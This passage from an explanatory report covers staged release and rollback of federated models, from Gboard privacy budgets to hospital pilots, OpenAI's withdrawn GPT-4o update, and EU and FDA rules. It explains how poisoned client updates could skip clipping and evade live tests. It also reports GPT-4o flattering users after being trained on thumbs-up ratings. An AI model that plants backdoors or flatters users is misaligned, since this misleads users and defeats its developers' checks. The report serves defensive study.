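The improvement was in the privacy budget, an upper limit on how much the released model can reveal about the data from any one device. On the scale Google uses, called zCDP, the budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215 in the best arm. The following formula converts a zCDP value ρ into ε, the more common measure of differential privacy:

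ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

Here δ is a small allowance for cases that the guarantee does not cover. With δ set to one in ten billion, ε falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7, a drop of less than half, even though the budget is three times smaller on the other scale.

### Was there a test for poisoning?

The live experiment tested usefulness and the privacy calculation limited what the model could leak, but neither tested for poisoning. Daly and colleagues report no poisoning test, nor do Xu and colleagues, though Google may run such tests without publishing them.

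Even a very large live experiment is a poor way to find a backdoor. If typing speeds vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 words per minute, an experiment with 3.5 million devices in each arm could detect a change in the average as small as about 0.02 words per minute. A backdoor that slowed one user in 10,000 by 5 words per minute would lower the average by only 0.0005, a fortieth of the smallest detectable change. A backdoor that suggested a particular company's name after a rare phrase might not affect typing speed at all.

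In 2019, Google relied on Android's attestation to keep fake devices and altered apps out of training. Bonawitz and colleagues expected this to give some protection against poisoning by compromised phones, but they did not address attackers who use many genuine, unaltered phones to steer a model.

Differential privacy should also weaken poisoning, but in the 2023 system each phone clipped its own update before sending it. Xu and colleagues state that their privacy guarantee covers "all well-behaved clients", which excludes phones that break the rules. An attacker who had altered the app could skip the clipping, and with secure aggregation the server could not see that the update was too large. The 2026 system should prevent this because phones send no updates. These are inferences from the two designs, and nobody has reported such attacks against Gboard.

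### What a rollback can undo

To roll back a release, a team needs an earlier model that it has kept and approved. GovTech Singapore advises operators to record which model this is before each upgrade, along with the code version and the exact software image. A restored model may not work properly without the software that prepares its inputs.

Restoring the previous model does not always remove a backdoor. If the attacker joined training six months ago and the team releases a model every month, the last five releases may contain the backdoor too. The team also has to discard the affected training checkpoints, or the next candidate would start from poisoned weights.

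The speed of a rollback depends on where the model runs. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch versions within hours. If the model runs on phones, each phone has to download the old version, and some will be offline. A project that publishes its weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, so it has to do all its testing before release.

Decryption keys in Google's newer system expire, which also limits how long a team can train on the data it collects. With 30-day keys, a team that collects data for six days has 24 days left to train. If the team then finds a problem in a live test, it will probably have to collect new data before it can retrain.

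### Proposals for hospitals and firms

The fullest descriptions of staged release for institutions are recommendations. Gorkhali and Shrestha, who based their July 2026 proposal on a review of the literature, did not try it out in a hospital. They recommend the following sequence:

1. Each hospital tests the candidate on its own data and sends its results, but no patient records, to the coordinator.
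2. The coordinator registers the candidate with its test results and approval status.
3. A small pilot group of hospitals uses it first.
4. If the pilot goes well, the others follow.
5. If performance drops, the data drift or a privacy control fails, everyone returns to the last approved version.

They would also pause any hospital that repeatedly fails validation or sends abnormal updates, and let it rejoin once it has fixed the problem. Somebody should review each case, since the hospital may simply have unusual patients.

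The choice of pilot sites matters more for hospitals than for phones, because there are far fewer hospitals. If a fault affects only one of 12 hospitals, a pilot at two hospitals chosen at random has a one-in-six chance of including it. A pilot at, say, a children's hospital and a rural clinic would reveal more than one at two similar city hospitals.

GovTech Singapore's guide to deploying federated learning, written for institutions, was also first published in July 2026 (GovTech Singapore, *Credits and Version History*, 2026). It contains one of the few explicit references to poisoning in advice on releases. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* lists a "robustness or poisoning test" among the tests a team should consider before release, to check whether abnormal updates from participants can distort the model's behaviour.

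A team could do this by planting harmless attacks in a copy of its system, as an operator of BaFFLe might. This tests the training process but does not show whether a real attacker has already put a backdoor in the candidate. To check for one, the team would need to examine the candidate itself, for instance with a trigger scanner.

The guide requires every new version to pass the privacy tests, the security review and the release gate, even if the previous version passed them all. The team should also test the rollback procedure, or schedule a test, before anyone relies on the system.

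### What institutions report doing

Interviews by Kuo and colleagues give some idea of how institutions work in practice. Of the 21 interviewees, 11 were involved in production systems and ten in proofs of concept.

All of them said that their projects relied on existing relationships and legal contracts. The contracts cover matters such as the training procedure, the data each party must supply, the use of the finished model and the penalties for breaking the rules. Kuo and colleagues point out that contracts add no technical defence against an attack, although they let the other parties retaliate through the law.

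In every deployment, a single trusted party coordinated the work, including aggregation and monitoring. In larger groups, an inner circle of more experienced institutions sometimes led decisions. A few members may therefore decide whether to release a model, even if it affects every member's patients or customers.

One interviewee from the finance industry explained that regulated firms already have procedures for approving new models, and that they monitor models after approval because a model may meet its target in testing and then fall short in use. The interviewee's federated project was still a proof of concept, so the remark is better evidence of how firms govern ordinary models than federated ones. Kuo and colleagues note that in a federation several organisations have to give their approval, and some may be uneasy about outsiders' ability to change their training data.

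Even ordinary faults can be hard to find, because developers usually have limited access to another institution's computers. Two interviewees doubted results from other sites even when no error had appeared. In one project, some hospitals' IT departments refused to give the developers administrator access, so researchers expected to have to visit in person.

Removing one participant's influence after release is also hard. Several researchers wanted institutions to be able to leave a project and withdraw their contribution. This is fairly simple if each institution trains a model separately and the coordinator merges them once, because the coordinator can subtract the departing institution's model. After many rounds of shared training, the contributions are too intertwined to separate, and the remaining participants may have to retrain from scratch.

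None of the interviewees described testing a model for backdoors before release. The researchers asked broad questions about adoption and its obstacles, so institutions may run such tests without having mentioned them. But the omission is consistent with the projects' general reliance on honest participants and contracts.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

The best-documented recent failure of a staged release was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The failure was unrelated to poisoning or distributed training. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

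OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks on the update, which included automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety evaluations, conversations with expert testers and a live comparison with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the live comparison seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the release tests measured it.

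OpenAI had to decide whether these doubts alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The live test may have been especially weak against this fault. One change in the update rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and the live comparison also used thumbs-up ratings. If flattery earns approval, it raises the score in both training and the release test, so the test does little to catch it.

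The update also combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. This is a good reason to test the finished candidate even if every individual update has passed its own check.

Within days, by Sunday, April 27, it was clear to OpenAI from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

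### Who may overrule a result?

People can overrule a check by releasing a candidate that failed or holding back one that passed. After the April update, OpenAI made it easier to hold back a model that passed. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability based on testers' judgement, even when the live comparison looks good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before launch.

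In Google's 2019 system, the server itself enforced the four conditions for a training task. Xu and colleagues do not say who approved the launches or who decided what to do when the live measures conflicted.

GovTech Singapore divides the authority between several roles. According to GovTech Singapore's *From Simulation to Cross-Silo Cloud Deployment*, the model owner sets the release criteria, while the project's sponsor accepts any remaining risks together with the people responsible for governance. GovTech Singapore's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* recommends formal sign-off for the release of a model, its deployment and the acceptance of remaining risks. Applied to the stages of a release, this could work as follows:

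- **Offline gate.** The model owner can reject a candidate, but cannot release a failed one without the sponsor and the governance leads.
- **Evaluation with participants.** A hospital can refuse to use a model that does badly on its own patients, whatever the average result.
- **Shadow running and live release.** The operator can stop a release as soon as an alarm goes off. Restarting it requires the model owner's approval.
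- **Rollback.** The operator on duty can return to the approved target at once and explain the decision afterwards.

The guide does not set out this exact division, but it follows from the roles. It should be easier to stop a release than to continue one, because a mistaken pause usually delays the release by a few days, whereas a bad model can harm people while the release continues. An exception is when the old model has a serious fault that the new one fixes.

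GovTech Singapore recommends logging whether each model should proceed, be revised or stop. If somebody overrules a failed test, the log should include the reason, so that an investigator can find it later. OpenAI could reconstruct its decision partly because people remembered or had recorded the testers' doubts. A federation of a dozen institutions would find it harder to reconstruct a decision.

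### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists data and model poisoning among the attacks these systems need measures to prevent. Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, so a new version with different accuracy may need new instructions.

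The Act defines these terms slightly differently from most research on federated learning. In the Act, data poisoning means manipulating the training data, and model poisoning means manipulating pre-trained components used in training. A malicious update from a participant does not clearly fit either definition. The Article also requires resistance to unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's weaknesses, but a participant is authorised to take part in the training. A regulator might well decide that the general duty of cybersecurity covers such attacks, but the wording is open to dispute.

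The required measures depend on the circumstances and the risks. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no particular test for backdoors. Technical standards should eventually give more detail, but they are late. Lawmakers gave this delay as one of the reasons for postponing the rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

As a result, Article 15 does not yet apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

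- **December 2, 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
- **August 2, 2028** for high-risk systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

A model inside a medical device could fall into the second group. Keyboard word suggestions would not normally count as high-risk, so the Article will probably have little direct effect on Gboard.

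In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing it. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the FDA approve certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Changes that follow the plan do not need a new submission. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

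A manufacturer could use such a plan to release new versions of a federated hospital model regularly, as long as each one passed the agreed tests. If those tests did not include a fixed reference, the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues simulated could occur even though every change followed the plan.
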